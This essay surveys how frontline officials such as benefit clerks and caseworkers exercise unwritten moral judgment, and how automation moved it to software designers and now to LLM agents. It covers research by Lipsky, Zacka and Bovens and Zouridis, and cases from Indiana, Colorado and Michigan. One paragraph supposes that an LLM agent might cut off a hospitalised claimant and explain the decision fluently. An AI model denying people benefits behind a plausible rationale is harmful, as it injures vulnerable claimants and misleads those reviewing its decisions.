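# Unwritten moral judgment in frontline jobs, and what happens when AI agents take them over

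## What frontline discretion is and how automation moves it

Benefit clerks, emergency dispatchers, insurance adjusters and content moderators apply written rules to particular people. The rules settle many cases. In the others, the worker has discretion, meaning they can choose the outcome because the rules allow more than one or don't settle the matter. Government agencies began moving parts of this work to computers in the 1960s, and AI can now take over more of it. Much of the work is ordinary processing, but some is moral judgment that nobody wrote down, and an organisation can lose or automate that judgment without noticing.

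In an invented case, a woman has to return a form by the first of the month to keep a benefit, but it reaches the office on the second because she was in hospital. Under the regulation, payment stops when a form is late, with no exception for hospital stays. The clerk who opens the envelope faces several hidden moral judgments, which are choices about need, fault, urgency, mercy or right that a job requires but no written rule states. These judgments come in five kinds.

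The clerk has to classify the case as a late form, a postal problem, or a claimant who could not manage her own affairs for a week. The label largely determines the outcome, and choosing it involves an unstated judgment about fault, such as whether she could have asked someone to post the form. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) gives the extreme example of prison guards who report inmates for "silent insolence" and decide for themselves whether a look amounts to insolence.

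A clerk who settles on "late" can still make an exception, departing from a rule's wording because following it in this case would defeat its purpose or do undue harm. Doctors at American veterans' hospitals seem to have made exceptions routinely. Their rules barred outpatient treatment, except that veterans awaiting admission could have tests beforehand. Few people on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. When a new policy permitted outpatient care, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. Lipsky infers that doctors had been listing outpatients as future inpatients to treat them, which seems right.

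The clerk also decides whom to serve first, since other envelopes are waiting on the desk, and how hard to enforce or to help. The clerk can record the date and stop, or ring the hospital and ask for a discharge letter. Police officers make this kind of choice constantly because they cannot arrest everyone they see breaking a law. Lipsky reports that they tend to be lenient with offenders who seem sorry and harsh with those who show disrespect.

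Finally, a manager may have told staff to close every late file by Friday. The clerk can comply, speak up, refuse, or escalate, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or knowledge instead of deciding it. Refusal can be quiet. New York State once introduced mandatory sentences aimed at drug traffickers, under which an addict on methadone who occasionally sold a dose faced life imprisonment. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging such people with other crimes whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done, and editorial writers praised him for it.

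Boston's housing clerks used the same sort of freedom for a worse purpose. Under federal pressure, the city's housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 that was meant to racially integrate its projects. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule, and some wanted to protect their traditional clientele of elderly, poor whites. Like the kindly doctors, they needed only a flexible clause and control of the paperwork. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files often went missing, and a clerk could help someone by finding theirs. The integration plan failed.

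### Why better rules do not remove these choices

Adding a hospital clause would still leave hard cases. Next month a form is late because the claimant's child was in hospital, and the month after that because the claimant was in hospital only for a morning. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) quotes Plato's argument that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone at once, because people and their actions differ and human affairs never stand still. Adding more clauses can even backfire. Lipsky describes American welfare regulations as so encyclopaedic and so often changed that staff could follow only the basics and had to pick among the rest. He adds that people do not want pure rule-following, because they want officials to respond to special circumstances as well as be impartial.

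Conflicting goals are a separate difficulty. A welfare office is supposed to support people's incomes and also reduce their dependence on that support. Legislators often cannot agree which goal matters more, so they leave the administration to settle it. The clerk then has to choose between the two goals when deciding whether to stop the hospital patient's payment.

Even a clerk with perfect rules would run short of time. Lipsky describes legal aid lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively working on about a dozen cases, and a court that dealt with 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Hiring more people helps less than expected because demand for a free service tends to grow until it fills the supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough extra drivers to restore the traffic jam. Similarly, when Boston opened small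 neighbourhood city halls, requests for city services rose by a third. Lipsky relies on examples like these and did not measure the effect across agencies, so his claim that no imaginable increase in resources would improve quality is probably too strong. It is hard to dispute, though, that somebody always has to choose who waits.

### How routines become policy

A street-level bureaucrat, in Lipsky's term, is a public employee, such as a teacher, police officer, judge or welfare worker, who deals directly with people and has discretion over what those people receive or suffer. Lipsky argues that the shortages and conflicts just described prevent these workers from judging each case afresh, so they develop habits that keep demand down and stretch their time. They lower their expectations of what the job can achieve. They also change how they see clients, so that the gap between what clients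 need and what they get seems more acceptable.

Clerks in the benefit office might have an unofficial habit of accepting forms up to three days late if the person telephones. If most of them do this, the real deadline is three days later than the legal one for people who know to telephone. Lipsky describes this effect when he writes that workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Ethnographers who have spent time in welfare offices describe such habits in much finer detail.

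Routines can also defeat a policy that an organisation's leaders sincerely support. In the late 1960s American life insurers announced that they would fund investment in poor black neighbourhoods. Their staff processed the loan applications in the usual way, and the money tended to go to people who could have obtained credit anyway. No individual had to be hostile for that to happen. A decision-maker's disposition, a stable leaning towards strictness, care or indifference, for example, also shapes how that person fills gaps in the rules. Two claimants with identical late forms may get different answers because different clerks handled their cases.

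### From the counter to the software team

Lipsky thought that society was not ready to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". The Dutch student grants office was already far along in doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in three stages.

In the street-level stage, officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for university without help.

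The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, which left officials less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which students and other agencies supply the data electronically and employees maintain the software without handling individual cases. By then the office operated an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or recommends a decision about a person using fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model.

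Automation brought gains, partly because software of this kind does not factor in whether someone came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It suggests that a partly automated office may do worse than a fully automated one.

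The second Dutch case, speeding fines, shows the losses more clearly. Before 1990, an officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system introduced that year, cameras record the offence, a central agency's computers send out a fixed fine, and the missing sign no longer counts. Bovens and Zouridis see this as a new form of arbitrariness that comes from rigidity instead of favouritism. They propose hardship clauses and a right to ask a member of staff to consider one's individual situation.

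Their main claim, though, is that discretion had moved to system designers, who choose the definitions, interpret the vague terms and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student finance system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. When a designer misreads a rule, the error reaches beyond one clerk's files to everybody's, including those of the many people who never appeal. The case of the woman in hospital may depend on whether someone on the software team gave the form a box for reasons.

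Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process routine cases under laws with an if/then structure. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Automating even a speed limit, about the simplest rule there is, leaves a designer much to decide. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented in 2013 by Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US military academy at West Point and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, describes an experiment that showed this. The researchers matched a car's speed record from an hour-long commute with speed limits, and 52 programmers, each working alone, wrote software to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in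 the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group was told to implement the letter of the law. Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

All of them had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets still ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

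The spread came from questions that the speed limit leaves open. Because a sensor takes readings continuously, a programmer has to decide whether one long stretch of speeding is a single offence or hundreds, and whether its length should matter. Police officers usually tolerate five or ten miles an hour over the limit, and the programmer must choose whether the software will too. Hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, which raises the question of whether the driver was at fault. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the programmers were asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

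The range overstates what would happen in a real agency. The groups had different instructions, which must account for some of it, and they were students without legal training rather than a government software team. A careful specification would presumably narrow the results a good deal. But whoever writes the specification would be making the choices about tolerance and fault, and the experiment shows that there are many such choices even when the rule is a single number.

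### What changes with LLM agents

By 2020, system-level agencies were applying fixed rules and also using data science to direct their resources and interventions (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). These methods typically produce a risk score, a number computed from a person's data that estimates how likely some outcome is. An office can use such scores to rank the late forms by likelihood of fraud, but the scores don't determine what it owes to someone who was in hospital.

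A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can read a case file and a policy and write a decision with reasons. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on an LLM, that carries out a task over many steps and can act through tools such as databases, email or payments. Hartzog and colleagues described programmers having to make every contextual choice in advance, but LLMs and agents change this. Given the regulation, the form and the discharge letter, an agent can decide the hospital case and restart the payment even if no designer thought of hospitals, though it might equally cut her off and give a fluent explanation for doing so.

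The model therefore fills gaps in the rules when it decides a case, as a clerk once did. It does so according to the disposition it acquired in training and any instructions the agency wrote. Discretion has moved back towards the individual case, but a model now exercises it instead of a person. Bovens and Zouridis partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they suggested that fuzzy logic, which lets software work with degrees instead of yes and no, might one day make digital systems less rigid.

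The established name for this is artificial discretion, which Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, define as the use of AI to "augment or automate the exercise of administrative discretion". The definition predates LLM agents but fits them well. They argue for artificial discretion largely on the grounds that human officials predict badly, tire, show bias, sometimes take bribes, and cost a lot even for semi-routine work. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, also sees AI as a possible remedy for inconsistent decisions by low-level officials, though he considers its opaqueness a drawback. Cheap agents could also ease the shortage of time that drives so many of Lipsky's routines, but they wouldn't help when legislators want two incompatible things.

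Young and colleagues are more cautious about how far this goes. They think automation suits tasks that need little discretion, and recommend using AI to support human decisions where the task is less structured or the outcome harder to define. They wrote that nobody knew at what level of discretion machines lose their advantage over people, and tests of how LLM agents handle exceptions have only begun to answer that question. They also worry about fairness between groups, and about managers who build overambitious systems because copying software costs so little. They sensibly compare the machine with an unaided official doing the same task in the same conditions. For the late form, that official is a clerk with a backlog and a manager who wants the file closed by Friday.

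## Welfare caseworkers: what they decide beyond the rules

In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka (2017) describes working for eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty office in a northeastern American city he calls Norville. He wanted to learn how the state looks to the staff behind the counter. The agency, a nonprofit funded almost entirely by government grants, helped close to 100,000 families a year apply for food stamps, public housing, winter heating aid and other programmes. Its staff also helped guard these programmes by checking clients' documents and judging whether their accounts were consistent.

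His instructions for the first morning were to greet people, ask whether they had an appointment, hand them a form and tell the case manager. The plan failed as soon as an elderly woman came in with a question. A man wanted to use the photocopier and said staff always let him. Someone else brought a letter for "John" and said it was urgent.

The heating season was starting, and that morning the office had stopped seeing people without appointments because its case managers had no time left. Many of the people Zacka turned away had taken time off work to come. A man with two screaming children swore at him. Zacka felt an urge to drop everything and help, then an urge to put the man in his place. Instead, he said he was just doing his job and moved on, shocked to hear himself say it after barely three hours.

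Then a case manager called Paulina told Zacka that one of her clients had not shown up, and that he could come and ask her if he thought someone without an appointment needed a meeting. So he had discretion after all, with very little to guide it. He could ask her to see somebody like the shouting father, whose need was obvious, or somebody who had kept quiet. Zacka had already wondered why people should lose out for staying composed. He also noticed that he could still use "just doing my job" as an excuse, because clients could not see how much discretion he had.

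Much of what caseworkers decide concerns attention and effort, and comes before any formal decision. A client who asks about heating may also qualify for food stamps, but she may learn this only if the caseworker thinks to mention it. If her payslip is missing, the caseworker can ring the employer or leave the file in the pile. If she says she missed an appointment because her child was ill, the caseworker has to decide whether to believe her. She can hardly appeal against these choices, since she won't know that anyone made them.

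Some workers go well beyond their job descriptions and help clients with their own money and time, as Einat Lavee describes in an essay in *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery* (Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues, 2025). They buy food or clothes for clients, fill in forms after hours, or call on personal contacts to get someone a service. No standard criteria govern this help, so it depends entirely on the worker. Lavee thinks it can close a gap for one client while widening the gaps between clients. This is plausible, because the help goes to people whom a worker happened to like, pity or notice.

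### How pressure narrows a worker

Zacka argues that a democratic state asks its frontline staff to be efficient, fair, responsive to individual needs and respectful. These demands constantly conflict. In an essay for the website Rorotoko, he gives the example of a client who opens up about a painful personal problem while the waiting room is full. Listening to the client is responsive and respectful, but it makes everyone else wait longer.

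How a worker handles such collisions depends on their disposition, which in Zacka's account includes what they notice in a case, how they feel about it, and how they understand their job. He describes three dispositions that he considers pathological, and the late benefit form from the woman in hospital shows how they differ. An indifferent clerk marks the form late and moves on to the next one. A caregiver calls the ward and spends the afternoon helping the woman, even finding out who is feeding her cat. An enforcer wants proof that she was in hospital.

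The indifferent clerk, the enforcer and the caregiver each meet a real requirement of the job. The indifferent clerk gets through the caseload and applies the same rule to everybody. *Which client is worthy of using discretion?* (Berg, Oldenhof and colleagues, 2024) describes the enforcer as someone who goes beyond the letter of the law to protect the system's fairness, by separating people who are truly entitled from those trying to take advantage. Each type goes wrong by neglecting the job's other requirements. *Book Review* (Sager, 2018) explains that caregivers risk paternalism and may neglect other clients with equal or stronger claims, while enforcers can become insensitive to need. The indifferent hide behind rules that are less rigid than they pretend. Some critics now make the same charge against AI systems.

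Zacka thinks people drift into these dispositions because the job is otherwise hard to bear. A caseworker has lofty aims, modest resources and a queue of people in trouble, and knows that clients and managers will both blame her when something goes wrong. She can't meet all the demands of the job, so she comes to see it as mainly the one she can meet. Zacka calls this moral specialisation and says it often happens unconsciously. It resembles the lowered expectations that Lipsky described, but Zacka is more interested in how it affects a worker's perception. A specialised caseworker may reason perfectly well about the problems she sees, but she sees fewer of them.

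Ethics training may not fix this problem, because it typically presents a dilemma and asks what to do. In the office, nothing marks a late form as a dilemma, and an indifferent clerk sees only that it is late. Hiring more dedicated people would not necessarily help either, since Zacka finds that competent, wholeheartedly committed workers can develop the same narrow view.

### Why an office needs a mix

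Zacka argues that individual workers should watch their own leanings and correct for them, and that offices should keep people of different dispositions, because colleagues who see a case differently irritate one another into noticing what they would have missed. In an office full of caregivers, for example, nobody would ask whether a favoured client's story made sense. At Norville the staff gave Zacka conflicting advice, and he had to choose whom to listen to. Case managers there compared each new client with familiar ones and asked which differences mattered, and so built up informal categories much finer than the official ones.

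Managers have to keep this going by sending mixed signals, for instance by praising both speed and patience. But if the signals contradict each other too sharply, workers face what Zacka calls impossible situations, where they can no longer act as the same person from one task to the next.

The argument explains well why a good office might tolerate disagreement, but it is less convincing about how that disagreement protects clients. A woman whose form reaches the enforcer benefits from having the caregiver in the same office only if the two discuss her case, and in a busy week they may not.

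Sager raises three further doubts. Zacka did his fieldwork in one agency, and prisons or immigration offices might look quite different. Narrowing may also be a rational response to an underfunded office, in which case the remedy is money or reform rather than better habits of mind. And the book barely covers how clients see any of this or how they could hold the office to account. One could add that eight months at a reception desk can't establish how common each disposition is or how many people lost benefits because of it, so Zacka's account is best read as an explanation of how decent staff come to treat people badly.

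### Agents of the state and agents of citizens

Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno studied the same kind of work by asking workers for stories. Between 1996 and 1999, at five sites in two American states, they interviewed 48 police officers, middle-school teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors, who help disabled people find work. According to the archived record of the project, *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*, participants first outlined two or three occasions when their sense of fairness or unfairness had affected a decision. They then told the stories into a tape recorder while the researchers interrupted as little as possible. Finally, the researchers asked each of them what "justice" meant.

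*Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (Maynard-Moody and Musheno, 2003) contrasts two accounts of frontline work. In the state-agent account, a worker applies laws, rules and procedures, and discretion matters mostly as something for managers to control. In the citizen-agent account, a worker responds to each person and their circumstances. The workers' own stories mostly fit the second account. When they explained their decisions, they talked about who the person was, their character and how they had behaved, and they often cited the rules to support a judgment they had already made.

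In the hospital case, a clerk speaking as a state agent would say that the form was late and stop there. Speaking as a citizen agent, the same clerk might say that this woman has never been late before, that she rang from the ward, and that cutting her off would be wrong. The clerk would then look for a way to justify that decision in the file, and could record the phone call as notice given on time. The same clerk might act as a state agent again with a different woman who had been rude on the phone last month.

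The disturbing part of the findings is that a "citizen agent," who responds to the person, may also act on dislike of that person. Workers went to extraordinary lengths for people they thought worthy and gave others grudging, minimal help, and sometimes abuse. Workers also cannot simply choose the warmer role, because they cannot shed the responsibility that comes with state-assigned power over others, a point Maynard-Moody and Musheno repeat in a later chapter, *'Playing the rules'* (2015). There they also ask how working the rules in this way produces fairness for some people locally and unfairness for others. Their 2022 edition adds a third account, the knowledge agent, to include what workers learn from their profession and from experience in the field.

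The method probably exaggerates how much the work feels like moral judgment. The researchers asked specifically for stories about fairness and chose participants deliberately instead of at random. People also remember troubling cases better than routine ones. The stories are good evidence of how workers justify departing from routine, but weaker evidence of how often they do so.

### Arguing over exceptions in Rotterdam

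Caseworkers usually make these judgments out of sight, but a project in Rotterdam brought some of these decisions into meetings. Neighbourhood social workers presented the cases of clients who were stuck between the rules of different departments, and asked officials responsible for income, housing or shelter to read an eligibility category generously or invoke a hardship clause. Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses as a remedy for rigid automated decisions, and the meetings show what happens when people try to use one. Berg and colleagues followed 33 of these meetings, covering 62 cases, between January 2021 and March 2022.

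The social workers, whom colleagues sometimes mockingly called caretakers, tended to present the client as a victim of circumstances or as a good citizen who deserved a break. Officials who resisted replied that the client was not needy enough or had been irresponsible. Both sides argued about the client's need or character. Considering need is reasonable, since a hardship clause exists for hardship. It is harder to see why being a good citizen or having been irresponsible should affect whether someone gets into a shelter.

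Research that Berg and colleagues review suggests that the criteria vary from place to place. Workers look for need, honesty, motivation and cooperativeness, but some give most weight to a commitment to work and others to vulnerability. A homeless man who has stopped answering letters would do badly with workers who prioritize commitment to work, but well with those who prioritize vulnerability. Discussing cases with colleagues can make decisions more consistent and reduce the effect of one person's prejudice, though it can also strengthen a prejudice that the group shares.

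The Rotterdam office was unusual because the project leaders had invited everyone there to be flexible. The researchers were also helping to adjust the project as it ran, and they pieced the storylines together from fragmentary discussion. Even so, officials who were allowed to make exceptions disagreed about who deserved one. A hardship clause lets someone make exceptions without specifying what the exceptions are for.

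### What changes when only the name changes

Fieldwork can't show whether a caseworker would have believed the same excuse from someone else, because no two clients tell quite the same story. Experimenters avoid this problem by sending identical requests under different names.

Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public offices in the United States, including school districts, libraries, sheriffs and job centres. Senders with white-sounding names received a reply 72 percent of the time. The rate was almost 4 percentage points lower for senders with black-sounding names, and the replies they got were less likely to be cordial. Further tests suggested that the cause was racial animus rather than officials' guesses about the sender's social class. White, Nathan and Faller (2015), in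 *What Do I Need to Vote?*, ran a similar test on more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 states. Senders with Latino names were less likely to get an answer than those with non-Latino white names, and the answers they got were of lower quality.

Both experiments bear directly on who gets information, which is one of the judgments caseworkers make all day, though neither involved a decision about benefits. A four-point gap is modest for one email, but a family that deals with a school, a job centre and a county clerk faces it repeatedly, and each missing reply looks like an ordinary oversight.

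American welfare programmes can impose a sanction, a cut in benefit, on clients who break programme rules. In *Deciding to Discipline*, Schram, Soss, Fording and Houser (2009) gave case managers in Florida invented files that varied the client's apparent ethnicity and whether the file included something discreditable, such as an earlier sanction. The discreditable detail made managers more likely to recommend a sanction for black and Latina clients, but not for white ones. The state's administrative records supported the finding for black clients, but the results for Latinas were mixed.

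A case manager can legitimately consider an earlier sanction, so anyone reviewing a single file would find a lawful reason and no sign of prejudice. The bias is in how much the same fact counts against different people, which is visible only when someone compares many files. It is a hidden moral judgment about fault, in which a case manager sees one client's earlier lapse as bad luck and another's as a habit.

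Officials can also treat people unequally without any prejudice about groups. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, matched applications for US disability insurance to the examiners who first decided them. Some examiners approve a larger share of comparable claims than others. They estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, a stricter or more lenient examiner could have changed whether they ended up with benefits. Two examiners picked at random would disagree about fewer people than that, because the figure covers the full range from the strictest examiner to the most lenient. Even so, many people's benefits depended on which examiner they happened to get. Among these marginal applicants, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits.

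Neither examiner was necessarily wrong. Marginal cases are, almost by definition, the ones the rules don't clearly settle, and one examiner may doubt a report of pain that another accepts. Examiners work largely from medical files, so variation this large can't come only from charm, rudeness or arguments at the counter, and moving decisions away from the front desk would not remove it.

### Like cases and unlike cases

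Raaphorst and colleagues distinguish two standards that this evidence shows can conflict. Equality means treating like cases alike, without arbitrary discrimination, while equity means treating unlike cases differently so that people reach equal outcomes. Someone who favours equality would send back every late form, but someone who favours equity would want to know whether the claimant was in hospital or simply forgot, and might also want to know whether the claimant reads poorly and has nobody to help with the form.

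The quantitative evidence supports the equality side. When officials have discretion, their decisions depend partly on the client's name and partly on which official handles the case. Supporters of equity have to assume that workers will pick out the differences that matter. Yet a caseworker who notices that one client is frightened and confused is relying on the same kind of quick impression that leads her to think another is lying. The excerpted findings in *Walking the Talk of Social Equity?* raise a further concern, that judgments of worthiness can leave behind the weakest clients, whom equity is supposed to reach.

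Experiments with matched emails favor the case for equality, however, because they can detect when an office treats like cases differently but not when it treats different cases alike. An office that cut off every hospital patient whose form came a day late, whatever their name, would pass such a test. The harm would show up in fieldwork, complaints or unpaid rent. None of the experiments measures how much hardship caseworkers prevent by bending a rule, so they can't show that an office would do better without exceptions.

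The two standards also agree more often than the dispute suggests. Ignoring an email because of the sender's name violates both, and an office could require staff to answer every enquiry within three days, or to tell everyone who applies for heating aid about food stamps, without sacrificing equity. Borderline disability claims are harder, because stricter criteria would make examiners agree more often but might also lead them to refuse people who can't work.

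The disagreement over exceptions is about whether workers can explain why they treated one person differently and apply the same reason to the next. A clerk who accepts a late form because the claimant was in hospital can satisfy both sides if she would accept it from any other claimant who was in hospital. Her office can check this only if it records the exceptions she refuses as well as the ones she makes.

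## Automated benefits offices in the United States

The invented case of the late form has a real counterpart in Indiana. In the autumn of 2008, Omega Young got a letter telling her to renew her Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. She had ovarian cancer and missed the appointment because she was in hospital. She phoned the office to tell them, but the state still cut off her benefits for "failure to cooperate", NPR reports. She lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments, and could no longer afford her medication or rent. According to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*, she won her benefits back on 2 March 2009, the day after she died.

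An indifferent clerk might have done the same to her in any decade, but Indiana had recently reorganised its welfare offices so that even a sympathetic worker could do little about a case like hers.

### What Indiana replaced

Until 2007, a county caseworker in Indiana had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. The economists Wu and Meyer (2023) write in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that applicants had to list every source of income and every expense, prove most of what they listed, and repeat much of this at each renewal.

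The ACLU, whose Indiana lawyers later sued the state, counted as many as 20 or 30 documents for one case. Fred Gilbert, who spent more than 30 years as a caseworker for refugee families in Fort Wayne, said in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* that the job was "to help people wade through the mess".

Governor Mitch Daniels thought the same closeness invited fraud. One caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. Daniels called the state's welfare system the worst in the country, but in 2007 its food-stamp error rates were slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan. The old casework had also allowed discrimination. As The Nation points out, white caseworkers across the country used vague tests such as a "suitable home" to keep black families off welfare until the 1960s.

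In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres, where software split each case into tasks and put them in a queue. Whoever was free took the next task, so applicants spoke to a different person each time they called. Workers could also no longer act on their own initiative to help a client prove eligibility.

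The software mostly divided up the work, so no single worker knew enough about a family to see why a document was missing. It did very little of the assessment of claims. People still interviewed applicants, and the state formally kept the final decision on eligibility.

### How a missing paper became a refusal

Documents went missing constantly. Families in Muncie faxed theirs to a processing centre 40 miles away in Marion, which local advocates called "the black hole in Marion". Wu and Meyer report a backlog of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009.

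Under the old system, a caseworker who noticed a missing payslip could ring the client. Under the new one, a gap in the file usually led to a denial under a standard code, such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income". The same label covered a page too dark to read, a missed call and a caller who gave up after 50 minutes on hold. *Caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) describes a nun who tried repeatedly to reschedule her interview, then lost her benefits because she was playing the church organ on the day. Managers measured staff on speed and a denial cleared the file, so staff had a reason to use the label freely. Some recommended denials early to make their figures look more timely.

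"Failure to cooperate" is a judgment about fault. Federal food-stamp rules distinguish a household that refuses to cooperate, meaning it could but clearly won't, from one that merely fails to. If there is any doubt, the agency must help the household instead of denying it benefits for refusing. Someone therefore has to find out why a document is missing, but Indiana's queue had no task for that.

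Sheila Perdue, who has severe hearing loss, took part in her telephone interview on time but struggled to hear, so she asked to meet in person. The interviewer refused. She then went to a help centre, got no help, and filled in the forms as best she could, but she lost her benefits.

The Indiana Supreme Court decided her lawsuit in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), giving claimants part of what they wanted. It held that the state's denial notices were unconstitutional because they gave only the code's wording, without specifying what the person had failed to provide. Claimants need that explanation to prepare a defence for a hearing. But the court also held that the state could deny food stamps for failure to cooperate, as long as it had first given the help the rules require. Perdue was entitled to reasonable accommodation for her disability, though not necessarily to a caseworker, and the state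 did not have to give claimants back a caseworker who knew their case.

### Who lost benefits

Stories like these can't show how many people lost out because of the new system. The 2008 recession was increasing claims while IBM's problems were pushing people off benefits, so a simple before-and-after count would mislead. Wu and Meyer avoided this problem because the system reached only part of the state. It started in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the roll-out in January 2009, leaving 33 of its 92 counties on the old system.

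Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in enrolment in the counties that switched and subtracts the change over the same period in those that didn't. This removes the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which seems reasonable here because their food-stamp enrolment had moved closely together for 18 years. Using counties in neighbouring states as an additional comparison also gave very similar results. The researchers left out the two most populous counties, which had never switched and looked too different from the rest.

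The table gives their estimates for food stamps (now officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), Medicaid, and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a small cash benefit for poor families with children.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | 24% lower | None |
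| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower, but not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The more often people had to renew, the more of them dropped out. To check whether this was because TANF families are poorer and cope worse with any paperwork, Wu and Meyer followed people who were receiving all three benefits before the change. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 percent and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, while their Medicaid enrolment barely changed. These were the same people dealing with the same call centres, so most of the gap must come from the programmes' own requirements.

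The system also had different effects at enrolment and renewal. New SNAP recipients in the switched counties had lower past incomes than new recipients elsewhere, which suggests that the hassle deterred better-off applicants. At renewal, needier recipients dropped out. Those leaving SNAP in the switched counties had incomes 7.9 percent lower than leavers elsewhere, and disability was 5.1 percent more common among them. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found something similar when SNAP offices scheduled renewal interviews late. The people who lost benefits as a result were as needy as the average recipient, and a quarter of such cases stayed off the programme for over a year.

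Caseworkers also seem to have been giving help that went unrecorded. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by roughly 2 to 3 percent in the switched counties, although IBM had no role in that programme. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers had been telling clients about other programmes, help that clients would not know they had missed.

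The system's defenders can point to one real gain, a sharp fall in Indiana's rate of SNAP overpayments after 2008 relative to the national rate. Some of the people who went without benefits were therefore probably not entitled to them. Christopher Holly, a Medicaid lawyer in Bloomington, thought the state had reversed the principle of letting ten guilty men go free to spare one innocent. Some trade-off between wrongly paying benefits and wrongly denying them is unavoidable, but Indiana's looks like a poor one because so many of the people who wrongly lost benefits were among the poorest.

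The estimates measure the combined effect of everything that changed at once, including the private contractor, the untrained staff and the lost faxes. They show what one badly run automation did, and a well-run one might do much better.

### How the contract ended

Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009, calling the plan a "flawed concept", and moved to a hybrid system that kept the call centres but brought back face-to-face contact. The state and IBM sued each other. The first judge sided with IBM in 2012, remarking that neither party deserved to win. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2016, finding that IBM had materially breached the contract. A new judge then awarded the state $128 million in damages, minus $49.5 million it owed IBM. The final ruling left IBM owing about $78.2 million, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, *Int’l Bus. Machines Corp.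 v. State* (2019).

Almost all of the damages covered Indiana's extra costs in building the hybrid system, for which it had to bring caseworkers back, and none were for people like Young. One justice objected to awarding those costs because IBM had never promised to build the more expensive version.

### Wrong rules in Colorado and false fraud in Michigan

Indiana's problems came mainly from how it handled papers and phone calls, while Colorado's came from errors in translating the rules into software. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron describes how programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any law. Citron objects partly on democratic grounds, because an agency normally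 has to announce a rule change and let the public comment. These programmers changed hundreds of rules without anyone, probably including themselves, noticing that they were making policy.

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to automate fraud accusations. When a claimant's report didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer in time, it could record the person as having committed fraud. Indiana's system also treated a failure to respond as the claimant's fault. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026). The state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93 percent did not involve fraud. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Australia's Robodebt scheme also left people to disprove a computer's claim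 against them.

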